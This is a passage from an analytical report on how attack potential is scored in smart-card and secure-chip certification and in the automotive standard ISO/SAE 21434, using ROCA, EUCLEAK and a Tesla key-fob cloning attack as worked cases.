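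One exception can change the result much more. The evaluator must discard the calculation with open samples if the attack is not practical without them, they are not public, and the developer formally declares that users can't reach the relevant function on chips in the field. The attack then no longer counts against the product. In the example, samples available to any company that signs a non-disclosure agreement would earn 2 points, and the attack would score 21. Under the exception, the product would get the highest band instead.

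This is hard to reconcile with ENISA's own warning that attackers might steal open samples or get them from an insider. The 2013 version of the exception was broader because it required only that the attack be impractical without the samples.

The current rules also cover *sibling products*, which are on sale and share relevant features with the target but have fewer protections. An attacker could practise on one of these instead of the target. If a sibling product is freely available but few people know it would work as a substitute, the samples count as restricted.

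### A laser attack in both columns

ENISA scores one physical attack in full, using hypothetical chips. The attacker shines a laser on a vulnerable chip to bypass an authentication check. The chip is bare or has a thin package that dissolves easily.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
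| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Not required: 0 | – |
| Subtotal | 8 | 10 |

The total is 18, so the chip withstands only Basic attackers. In the general table, if both phases together take less than a month, the attack scores 4 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 11 is also in the Basic range.

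The same chip scores higher in tougher packaging if the developer includes the package in the evaluation. In one version, the chip lies between two boards with resin in the gaps, and the attacker must cut through them without damaging the chip. This adds 1 point for identification and 2 for exploitation, for a total of 21 (Enhanced-Basic). In another version, the chip is glued to a second chip that it needs to work. The attacker has to separate the two and reconnect them through a purpose-built board, which adds 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation, for a total of 24.

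These extra points are meant to cover all the effort of removing the package. ENISA reserves the hardest class for packages that require multiple experts and rare bespoke tools. Scoring those experts and tools under expertise and equipment instead would give 15 points for identification and 16 for exploitation. The total of 31 would put the chip in the High band instead of Enhanced-Basic.

ENISA says the methods for removing packages are less mature than those for other attacks and that countries have not yet harmonised them, so each certification body decides what counts as a standard method. Two bodies could therefore put the same package in different classes. A difference of one class changes the total by 3 points, enough to move the chip from Basic to Enhanced-Basic.

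### Security boxes and PSA Certified

Two other communities have adapted the two-column method. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers devices with protective enclosures, such as payment terminals and the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours. PSA Certified covers the part of a chip that protects a connected device's keys and start-up software.

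| | Smart cards | Security boxes | PSA Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Number | Type and number | Number |
| Window of opportunity | Not scored | Scored in both phases | Not scored |
| Open samples | Up to 9 points | Not scored | Normally not scored |
| Highest scored grade of design knowledge | Critical+ | Sensitive | Critical |
| Points for an expert (identification, exploitation) | 5, 4 | 2, 3 | 5, 4 |
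| Lowest acceptable total at the strictest level | 31 | 35 | 25 |

Window of opportunity is scored again for security boxes because long access to a device can increase the risk of detection. Access of less than a day is moderate and access of at least a week is difficult, so an attack that needs three days at the device has no defined level. The choice between moderate and difficult changes the total by up to 4 points.

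A sample of a security box scores more points the closer it is to a working device. One without its final firmware scores 1, one that works but can't join a real payment network scores 2, and a fully operational one scores 4. Two samples of the same type count as 1.5, and three or four count as 2. Because this produces half points, the bands begin at 14, 16, 25 and 35.

The security-box rules also define a working day as 8 hours and a working week as 40. If a computer runs unattended, the evaluator divides the elapsed time by three, because it can run 24 hours a day. For an attack with several steps, the evaluator adds up the hours and then looks up the points for the total. This avoids the problem with WELMEC's rule, which keeps only the longest step's score.

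GlobalPlatform takes its points from the smart-card table. A chip must resist every attack of up to 15 points at Level 2, 20 at Level 3 and 24 at Level 4. These limits match the smart-card bands, so a Level 4 chip withstands Moderate attackers. Open samples normally earn no points, because GlobalPlatform assumes that attackers can obtain chips that the manufacturer has not yet loaded with keys and locked. It also gives no points for getting malicious code to run in the less protected part of the device, because it assumes the attacker can already do this.

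Some of GlobalPlatform's rules remove choices that could lead assessors to different results. For password guessing, assessors count the time needed for a 50% chance of success. This settles the earlier disagreement between WELMEC and Common Criteria in Common Criteria's favour. If an attack appears to score just above the limit, the laboratory must carry out the attack instead of relying on the estimate.

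Software remains harder to fit into the scheme. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from one of its expert groups, uses the smart-card method to rate attacks. Its topics include a rating method that suits software attacks and a way to handle weaknesses that nobody can show to be exploitable.

### Keeping scores consistent

The definitions leave room for judgement, so the smart-card community also relies on shared examples and regular contact between assessors. *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (Boswell, 2012) described this approach from the point of view of a British evaluation laboratory. Smart cards then had more than 500 Common Criteria certificates, by far the most of any product category. The managers of the international recognition arrangement wanted to extend the smart-card approach to other products.

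JHAS, a standing working group on hardware attacks, is the central body. Chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies all take part, including some that compete with each other. Boswell argued that such a group needs the same people to attend regularly and needs the authority to get its results adopted. He thought detailed attack descriptions help laboratories score attacks consistently, but that the ratings need regular review as new attacks accumulate.

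In 2013, the relevant certification body decided when a new technique had matured. Harmonising these decisions was one of the group's tasks, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA's version 2 is based. ENISA now has the certification bodies harmonise them within EUCC.

The group also helped compile a catalogue of attack methods, which includes physical changes to the circuit, measurements of power use, faults that reveal keys, attacks on random number generators and malicious applications. Laboratories must consider every method in the catalogue. They agree with the certification body on which ones to carry out, and are encouraged to look for others. The catalogue makes a laboratory less likely to miss an attack that another would have tried.

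ENISA's guideline is that testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months, and a laboratory that departs from this has to explain why. Without this guideline, one laboratory might find an easier attack than another simply because it spent longer looking.

Laboratories also need authorisation, which the Polish laboratory was seeking. They must show technical competence and the ability to protect confidential information.

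The evaluator proposes a score for each attack and gives reasons for each factor. The developer can challenge the score before certification, and if they can't agree, the certification body decides. These challenges may catch mistakes, but the developer has an interest in a higher total, and the card's future users take no part in the discussion.

These measures could plausibly reduce disagreement, but they aren't evidence that laboratories agree. Boswell's list of remaining challenges began with the word "repeatability" three times in a row.

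### What outsiders can check

The points, bands, definitions, price limits and tool list are public, and so is the laser example with its total. Only an outline of the catalogue is published. One entry describes how a malicious application on a card could obtain another application's key. The attacker finds the key's location in a memory dump, loads the malicious application, makes the card treat a memory address as an ordinary object, and uses a physical disturbance to get past the barrier between applications. The description doesn't include points for this attack. ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies for more detail and for reference ratings.

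Outsiders normally can't see a laboratory's technical report, so they can't tell whether a certified card passed with 31 points or 45, or whether its score depended on an exception for open samples. They also can't compare how two laboratories rated similar attacks.

GlobalPlatform's guide publishes worked ratings, which lets readers check them for errors. In an example where the attacker has to disturb the chip twice, exploitation takes up to a week and scores 6, but the guide's table gives 4 for that time, so the total should be 21 instead of 23. Another example, involving a flaw in the start-up check, scores 3 for standard equipment, although according to the accompanying comment the attack needs no equipment. Neither error changes which levels the attack counts for, but a reader can find both in a few minutes. If a laboratory made the same mistake in rating a smart card, only people with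 access to its report could notice.

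## Certified chips that were later broken

Outsiders can't read the reports in which laboratories score certified chips, but researchers who break one usually publish how long the attack took and what it needed. Anyone can then estimate a score and compare it with the level on the certificate. This comparison is possible for two flaws in chips from Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips.

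### ROCA: predictable RSA keys

An RSA public key is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can sign and decrypt as the key's owner. Recovering them is infeasible if they are long and random. But finding random primes is slow on a smart card, so Infineon's library constructed them with a formula. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that the formula could produce far fewer primes than the key length suggests. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of randomness.

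For an earlier study, the researchers had collected keys from many smart cards and noticed odd statistical patterns in Infineon's. They worked out the structure from the keys alone, without seeing the library's code, then adapted a 1996 method that recovers a whole prime from partial knowledge of it.

The attack needs only the public key, so the attacker never has to touch the card. Its cost depends on the key length:

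| Key length | Worst-case time on one processor core | Worst-case cost of rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 billion years | $366 billion |

On average, an attacker needs half as much computing time. The work is easy to split between machines, so an attacker with about 850 cores could recover a typical 2048-bit key in a month.

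Nemec and colleagues found the library in products certified at EAL5+. EAL5 is a standard package of Common Criteria requirements that includes AVA_VAN.4. The plus sign means that the sponsor added requirements to the package, usually AVA_VAN.5 for smart-card chips.

Infineon was using the library by 2012 at the latest, and the flaw went unreported for about five years. According to the team's disclosure page, *ROCA* (2017), they found the flaw at the end of January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February and went public on 16 October.

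By then, vulnerable keys were in wide use. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 71,417 had them on their identity cards. At an average of about $20,000 per key, breaking all of those would cost about $1.4 billion, but many criminals could afford to break one. Attack potential describes the breaking of one key, because the exploitation score covers a single card.

### EUCLEAK: a leak in elliptic-curve signatures

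In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures. The duration of one step in the calculation depended slightly on secret numbers. An attacker who recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed could detect these timing differences and work out the signing key.

Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. Someone who extracts its key can make a clone. To learn how Infineon's code behaved, he practised on a smart card that anyone could buy. The card had a similar chip and let him run his own programs.

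The attacker has to open the device and record emissions for a few minutes. Roche's equipment cost roughly €10,000. His calculations took about a day, and he expected better software to cut this to less than an hour.

By Roche's count, nobody reported the flaw in 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations. These were at AVA_VAN.4 for trusted platform modules, the security chips in PCs, and AVA_VAN.5 for other products. His list of affected certificates includes one for Infineon's M7892 chip, which Nemec and colleagues also cite for the flawed RSA library. Evaluators therefore passed the same chip with both flaws.

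### Estimated scores before and after publication

On the smart-card table, a product needs at least 31 points to meet AVA_VAN.5 and 25 to meet AVA_VAN.4. The scores below are estimates based on the effort the researchers reported. No certification body has published ratings for these attacks.

Each attack appears at three stages: before anyone has published it, after a research paper explains it, and after a complete tool becomes available. The third stage is hypothetical for both attacks. The ROCA estimate is for a 2048-bit key.

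| | ROCA: unpublished | ROCA: paper | ROCA: public tool | EUCLEAK: unpublished | EUCLEAK: paper | EUCLEAK: public tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification: samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification: equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
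| Exploitation: all factors | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Estimated total | 23 | 21 | 15 | 22 | 20 | 15 |

ROCA's 12 exploitation points are 6 for up to a month of computing, 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for specialised equipment. ENISA counts cloud services as equipment and gives hundreds of linked PCs as an example of the specialised class. EUCLEAK's 9 points are 3 for less than a day, 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for a specialised measuring bench.

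Both attacks score well below 31 even before publication, and they stay below it under assumptions that make them harder to carry out. If developing ROCA required a computing cluster, and an expert then needed more than a month for every key, it would score 29. If developing EUCLEAK took experts in two fields, and an expert then needed up to a week for each device, it would score 27. Both chips would still fail AVA_VAN.5, although they would meet AVA_VAN.4.

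If an assessor went only by ENISA's price limits, each of Roche's tools would probably count as standard, and the estimate for EUCLEAK before publication would fall from 22 to 18.

Publishing an attack lowers only its identification score, because the exploitation score is already based on a second attacker who has a complete script. A paper saves the time of rediscovering the flaw, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the expertise needed, since implementing a newly published attack is expert work under ENISA's definitions. A tool that others can simply run lowers both scores.

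Withholding such a tool may not delay other experts for long. Nemec and colleagues released a program that recognises weak keys but withheld the one that breaks them. Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange reconstructed the attack from the limited first disclosure. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the EUCLEAK attack after a request in late 2024.

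The knowledge score is 0 throughout because neither research team needed confidential design information. If an insider had first found the flaw by reading source code, the code would probably have counted as sensitive, giving a score of 4 before publication. Once a paper revealed the flaw, other attackers would no longer need the code, and the score would drop to 0.

This is why Nemec and colleagues object to how certification awards points for secret designs. They accept that secrecy may put a flaw beyond some attackers' reach, but argue that it also delays discovery, so more vulnerable devices are in use when someone finds the flaw. In ROCA's case, secrecy didn't stop the people who broke the keys, but it may have stopped less capable attackers, who wouldn't have published their failures. The case therefore doesn't show that secrecy should earn no points.

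### A wrong score or a missing attack

A low total means that the product didn't deserve its level. The laboratory may have considered the attack and scored it too high, or it may never have listed the attack. Better definitions and point values could fix the first problem, but no scoring formula can fix the second, because assessors can't score an attack they haven't thought of.

ENISA's list of attack methods seems to have no heading that fits ROCA. It has one for attacks on random number generators, but ROCA works even if the generator is perfect. None of the headings is specifically about primes that a library constructs badly. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon provided the library without source code, even for certification. If so, evaluators would have had to notice the pattern in the keys, as the researchers did.

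A laptop can check a key for the pattern in microseconds, so the hard part was thinking to look for it. An earlier warning came in 2013, when Bernstein and colleagues factored 184 RSA keys from Taiwanese citizen cards. Those cards were also certified, but their fault was in the random number generator.

 Those cards were certified too, although their fault was in the random number generator.

EUCLEAK is harder to classify. Measuring a chip's emissions is a listed method, and laboratories routinely test for such leaks. Most likely, they never examined this step of the calculation closely enough. Or a laboratory may have noticed the timing differences and rated an attack exploiting them at 31 points or more. On the estimate above, that would be an error of about nine points. The laboratories' reports would settle the question, but they are confidential.

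Eighty evaluations also involve fewer than eighty independent searches for attacks. When a company builds a product on a certified chip, the laboratory evaluating the product can rely on the chip's earlier evaluation and concentrate on what the company added. If the first laboratory overlooks an attack, later ones may have little reason to look for it.

### What a certificate promises

Certifiers can reply that a certificate only describes a product's resistance on the day they issue it. The BSI, the German agency that certified the M7892, states in its certification reports that attack methods evolve and that the product needs to be reassessed against new ones. A product may also still meet its level if the new attack is hard enough. For example, breaking a 4096-bit key with ROCA would take about a billion years.

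The first reply is reasonable for a technique that didn't exist at the time of the evaluation, but it is weaker here because both attacks used established ideas. The mathematical method behind ROCA was 16 years old by 2012, and researchers had known since the 1990s that timing differences can reveal keys. AVA_VAN.5 is also meant to cover more than a list of published attacks, because an attacker with High attack potential can develop new techniques.

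The second reply fails at AVA_VAN.5 because both estimated scores are too low to support it. Other ratings can make a break look less serious. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, EUCLEAK has a CVSS severity of 4.9 out of 10, which counts as medium, and a thief may also need the victim's user name, PIN or password. Those credentials help protect the account, but they don't affect whether the chip keeps its signing key secret, which is what the evaluators had to test.

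### What the European scheme requires

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 sets out what happens under EUCC, the EU's certification scheme, after somebody finds a flaw in a certified product. National schemes certified the chips in both cases, but certifiers would now follow these rules after a similar discovery.

The certificate holder, usually the manufacturer, must record any potential vulnerability and analyse its impact. Where applicable, the analysis includes a new attack potential calculation that takes the certificate's AVA_VAN level into account. The holder must also warn holders of certificates for products built on the affected one. If the vulnerability is likely to affect conformity, the holder sends a report to the certification body or the national authority.

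If only an attacker stronger than the claimed level could exploit the flaw, it is a residual vulnerability. The certificate can stand, but the holder must keep monitoring the flaw. If an attacker at or below the claimed level could exploit it, the holder must propose a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy is possible, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

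Chips that are already in use may be difficult to fix. Nemec and colleagues point out that cards often store the RSA library in read-only memory, which can't be updated. Owners of those cards could generate keys elsewhere and import them, or switch to another algorithm. Computer makers released updates for many trusted platform modules. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe from EUCLEAK, but owners can't install new firmware on older ones.

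Under the new calculation, a product can also lose its certificate because an attack is published. Suppose a chip's easiest known attack scored 33 points when the chip was certified. If a public tool then removed 8 points, as in the ROCA estimate, the total would be 25 and the chip would no longer meet AVA_VAN.5. A chip that started with 40 points would still meet it after the same reduction, but buyers can't tell from the certificates which chip had the higher score.

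Certification bodies partly control when such a drop happens, because they decide when the effort of developing a technique stops counting toward the score. The manufacturer calculates the score first, even though it has an interest in a high one, and the certification body reviews the calculation as a safeguard.

### Counting vulnerabilities across certified products

Two famous breaks are too few to show how often certification fails, but the *sec-certs* research project looks at the whole field. Its 2023 paper describes software that collects all Common Criteria certificates and matches them to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws. The software also follows references between certificates, so users can trace a flaw in a chip to the passports or payment cards that contain the chip.

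This helps find affected products, a task the project's researchers describe as arduous because certification documents are unstructured and the links between products are unclear. After ROCA, for example, a buyer would want to know every certified product that used the RSA library, including those sold under other companies' names.

The counts are much weaker evidence about the accuracy of attack potential scores. A certificate can be correct even if the product has a flaw, because exploiting the flaw may take more effort than the certified level covers. To test a score, a researcher would need the laboratory's total for the attack and a measurement of the effort the attack actually took. The database contains neither, and no total exists if the laboratory never listed the attack.

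Certification levels are also hard to compare. Smart-card chips tend to be certified at high levels and operating systems at lower ones, and far more people can search an operating system for flaws. Fewer reported flaws at AVA_VAN.5 could mean that the chips are stronger, or that few researchers have the skills and equipment to test them. A fairer comparison would use similar products that had received similar scrutiny.

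A product may also have no reported flaws because nobody has looked for them. The *sec-certs* paper was published in 2023, before EUCLEAK was disclosed, so any count in it would have missed that flaw, which had already been in certified chips for more than a decade.

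## The car-industry standard ISO/SAE 21434

Common Criteria uses the attack potential total to determine whether a product gets its certificate, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 uses it as one of two inputs to a risk value. Car makers use that value to decide which weaknesses to fix. They and their suppliers usually do the scoring themselves during design, often before there is a finished part to attack.

### From an asset to a risk value

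The standard calls the procedure threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* illustrates it with a car's brakes. Engineers first list the assets, here the messages that tell the brakes to act, and the properties each asset must keep. Brake messages must be genuine and unaltered. They then describe what happens if one of these properties is lost (the car brakes fully at high speed and collides with another vehicle) and what could cause the loss (someone sends forged messages over the car's internal network).

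Next they rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy. They also identify the attack paths and rate the feasibility of each. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the most feasible one, much as the successful attack that requires the least attack potential decides a Common Criteria verdict.

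A matrix then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Companies can choose their own matrix. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's example:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The company can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it. The standard sets no risk value at which a company has to act. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) counts this among the standard's main limits, because two makers could find the same risk in the same part and treat it differently. Breier and Hou write in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) that, in their experience,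 companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher. With that threshold, a company would fix a weakness with major impact if an attack on it had medium feasibility, but might not if the feasibility was low.

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is binding in more than 55 countries. To get a vehicle type approved under it, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. It doesn't prescribe a way to score attacks, but according to slides by Mackay (2021) of General Motors, a draft UN document on interpreting the regulation mapped its requirements to ISO/SAE 21434. Mackay called the standard a safe option for showing compliance.

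### EVITA and HEAVENS

Two research projects had already adapted the Common Criteria points for cars. EVITA, which published its method in 2009, kept all five bands and turned them into feasibility ratings from 5 (Basic) to 1 (Beyond High). Its impact scale also depends on the number of vehicles, so life-threatening injuries score 3 if one vehicle is involved and 4 if several are. EVITA also factors in whether the driver could still avoid an accident, and it gives a separate risk value for each kind of harm.

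HEAVENS leaves out elapsed time on the grounds that it mostly follows from the other four factors. It scores each of those four from 0 to 3 and weights them equally. It also splits window of opportunity into how close the attacker has to get and how long the target is exposed. For impact, HEAVENS combines the four kinds of harm into one number, with safety and financial harm weighted ten times as heavily as operational and privacy harm.

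*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* applies both EVITA and HEAVENS to an attack in which someone poses as a traffic authority and sends cars a false speed limit. EVITA rates the attack's feasibility at 2 out of 5. HEAVENS rates it as high, because the comparison uses a quick version of HEAVENS that considers only how close the attacker has to be. ISO/SAE 21434 recommends a similar shortcut as one of its methods.

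### The points and ratings

The standard recommends three ways to rate feasibility: attack potential, the exploitability part of CVSS, or the attack vector alone. The points for attack potential are in an informative annex, so companies may change them. Breier and Hou and *Risk Assessment Graphs* give the same values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 1 month: 4; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
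| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Except for time, the points are the same as in the general Common Criteria table, though the two highest levels of knowledge have new names. *Risk Assessment Graphs* lists the last level of access as "difficult/none" and gives it 10 points. The general table gives no total when access is too short for the attack to work. If an assessor gave such an attack 10 points for access and none for the other factors, it would be rated highly feasible even though it can't succeed.

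The totals map to the feasibility ratings as follows:

| Total | Common Criteria band | ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

ISO/SAE 21434 merges the lowest two Common Criteria bands into one rating, high feasibility. In Common Criteria, a product whose lowest-scoring successful attack scores 9 fails every level, while a score of 10 meets the first two levels. In the car standard, both attacks have high feasibility. High is the most cautious rating, so the merger isn't dangerous, but it makes the rating less useful for setting priorities. A maker could raise the effort of an attack from 0 points to 13, which might mean the attacker now needs an expert and bespoke equipment, and the risk value would stay the same.

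### Why seven weeks can score 17 points

The general table divides the period between one month and six months into five steps, worth 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 points. The car standard treats the whole period as one step worth 17 points, the score that the general table gives only to attacks taking between five and six months. An attack that takes seven weeks therefore scores 17 points under the car standard instead of 7.

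The ISO/SAE 21434 table gives at least as many points for time as the Common Criteria table for any length of attack, so any difference makes the attack look harder. Its time score also jumps by 13 points once an attack takes longer than one month, which is more than the medium and low ratings span together.

*Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, by Pickford, Attale and colleagues, and *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, both attribute a more lenient column than this one to the standard. It gives 0 points for up to a week, 1 for up to a month, 4 for up to six months, 10 for up to three years and 19 for anything longer. Röttgermann and colleagues place their version in an annex I. The published standard has eight annexes, which should run from A to H, so the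 column probably comes from an earlier draft.

Suppose an expert (6 points) with specialised equipment (4) needs seven weeks, but no inside knowledge and no special access. The columns give these results, with the car standard's ratings applied to every total:

| Source of the time column | Points for seven weeks | Total | Feasibility | Risk if impact is severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickford and colleagues; Röttgermann and colleagues | 4 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
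| General Common Criteria table | 7 | 17 | Medium | 4 |
| EVITA, as given in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* | 10 | 20 | Low | 3 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 17 | 27 | Very low | 2 |

A company that acts on risks of 3 or more would address this attack under every column except the standard's own. If the expert finished in four weeks, the standard's column would also give a total of 14 and a risk of 4. Engineers estimating at the design stage how long an attack will take can easily be wrong by three weeks.

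### Cloning a Tesla key

Pickford and colleagues score an attack that Wouters and colleagues demonstrated on the Tesla Model X's keyless entry system. The attacker carries a modified control unit from another Model X and gets within Bluetooth range of the owner's key fob. The unit wakes the fob using the vehicle identification number, which anyone can read through the windscreen. It then sends the fob a malicious firmware update, which the fob accepts because it doesn't check whether firmware is genuine. The altered fob provides a code that unlocks the car. The attacker gets in, connects to the diagnostic port and pairs a second key with the car.

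| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a week | 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient, to build the device | 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted, to build the device | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, because owners regularly park in public places | 1 |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 7 |
| Total | | 14 |

The feasibility is medium. In the standard's own column, an attack that took more than a day would score 1 for time, and the total of 15 would still be medium. Pickford and colleagues rate the impact as moderate for safety and operation, and major for money and privacy. The highest of the four ratings counts, so the overall impact is major. In the example matrix, major impact and medium feasibility give a risk of 3.

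The weakest part of Pickford and colleagues' rating is the time score. They describe it as the time since somebody published the attack, but in the standard it covers the time needed to find the weakness and exploit it. Their scores for expertise and knowledge, however, rate the person who builds the device. If that person needed more than a month, the time score would be 17 and the total 31, which would make the feasibility very low and the risk 1. A thief who buys the finished device might need no skill or inside knowledge, which would leave 1 point for access and 7 for equipment. That attack would have high feasibility and a risk of 4.

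### The two simpler methods

The attack-vector method rates feasibility only by how close the attacker has to get. Feasibility is high for an attack over a wide network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

The CVSS method multiplies four numbers, for the attack vector (V), the complexity of the attack (C), the privileges the attacker needs (P) and whether a user has to do something (U):

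E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Easier conditions have larger numbers, and an E of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. For a physical attack, V is 0.20, so even if every other condition is as easy as possible, E is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.91. Breier and Hou point out that every physical attack therefore gets the lowest rating in both methods, however easy it is.

The key-fob attack needs Bluetooth for its first steps and physical access for the last one, so the result depends on which step the assessor uses:

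| Method | Result | Feasibility | Risk with major impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | 14 or 15 points | Medium | 3 |
| CVSS, physical access | 0.52 (high complexity) to 0.91 (low complexity) | Very low | 1 |
| Attack vector, physical access | – | Very low | 1 |
| Attack vector, Bluetooth only | – | Medium | 3 |

If the CVSS assessor also counted only the Bluetooth link, E would be 1.62 with high complexity, which is above the limit for very low. But without the physical step, the thief could open the car but would not have a working second key. Scoring the whole attack gives a risk of 3 by attack potential and 1 by either of the other methods. A company that acts on risks of 3 or more would therefore fix the key fob only if it used attack potential.

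The simpler methods can also overrate feasibility. Suppose a team of experts in different fields needs a year to break into a car over the mobile network. Time and expertise alone add up to 27 points, so the attack potential method rates the feasibility as very low. The attack-vector method rates it as high. If the impact is severe, the risk is 2 by the attack potential method and 5 by the attack-vector method.

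Costantino and colleagues cite an earlier study of the annex, which found that the three methods are not equivalent or interchangeable and that companies could make misinformed decisions as a result. Breier and Hou's calculation supports this and is easy to check because it uses only the published weights and thresholds.

They also apply the methods to an invented but realistic gateway, the control unit that passes messages between a car's networks. Every car of the type has the same secret for diagnostic access, and anyone with a spare unit can read it through an open debug port. The attack-potential method gives this attack 3 points and a risk of 4. The other two methods give it a risk of 1, the same as they would if the secret were in a well-tested secure chip. These two methods rate all seven physical attacks on the gateway at a risk of 1 or 2, so a company with a threshold of 3 would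 fix none of them.

The gateway's impact ratings are assumptions, but the limit on physical attacks doesn't depend on them. This limit matters because physical attacks are a real threat. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components and found that all of them needed physical access for the decisive step. Regulation 155 also lists the extraction of cryptographic keys and leftover debug ports among the threats that makers have to consider. Under the two simpler methods, a maker can consider such a threat and dismiss it without assessing how well the part resists it.

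### Who the attacker is

Attack potential can tell an open port from a hardened chip, but it has the opposite problem. One physical attack can get any of the four ratings, depending on assumptions that have nothing to do with the part. Breier and Hou's example is an electromagnetic pulse that makes a control unit skip the check on its start-up software or an update:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk with major impact |
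|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, on their own unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low | 1 |
| Repeats it on their own unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High | 4 |
| Repeats it in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 3 |
| Repeats it on a stranger's car | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low | 2 |

Part of this variation comes from the difference in score between finding an attack and repeating it. Smart-card evaluators score the two separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 has one column for both. The difference is especially large here because the score jumps at one month.

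The rest comes from access, since owners have unlimited time with their own cars. Some also have a reason to attack them, for example to defeat a speed limiter or wind back the odometer. If a whole model range shares a secret, an attacker can buy a used control unit and extract the secret at home. Removing a part from a stranger's car and putting it back unnoticed is much harder.

Published scores differ by as much as these assumptions suggest. Pickford and colleagues give 31 points, or very low feasibility, to an attack in which O'Flynn used an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit accept a wrong password. Breier and Hou also draw on O'Flynn's work, but give 11 points to such an attack when an owner repeats it. The two teams give the same points for time and expertise, but differ by 10 for access, 7 for knowledge and 3 for equipment. Breier and Hou count the knowledge as public because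 the researchers who carried out such attacks had no confidential information.

Breier and Hou propose fixed rules to limit these choices. Assessors should score an attacker who repeats a known attack, unless there is evidence that the development work must be redone for each unit. They should assume the widest access that any relevant attacker has. A part should get no credit for resisting the attack until a supplier provides evidence that it does. In their gateway example, extracting a car's message keys from a secure module scores 27 if the module has a suitable evaluation report and 8 if the same module has none. When the impact is severe, the report lowers the risk from 5 to 2.

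These rules should make ratings more uniform, but Breier and Hou haven't tested whether assessors who follow them agree, or tried the method on a real product under development. All ten attacks they examined succeeded, so those cases can't show how often the rules would require expensive tests of parts that are already secure.

Breier and Hou also compare some attacks without using points. If one attack requires no more than another on any of the five factors and does at least as much damage, engineers should address that attack first. For instance, reading a key through an open debug port requires no more on any factor than recovering it from measurements of the chip's power use, so testing the chip against power analysis makes little sense while the port is open.

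### What exida's assessors found in practice

Röttgermann and colleagues work for exida, a company that assesses compliance with ISO/SAE 21434. They observed that organisations commonly rate feasibility with HEAVENS, which isn't among the standard's three recommended methods. They wanted to know whether its results are close enough to those of attack potential scoring to be acceptable.

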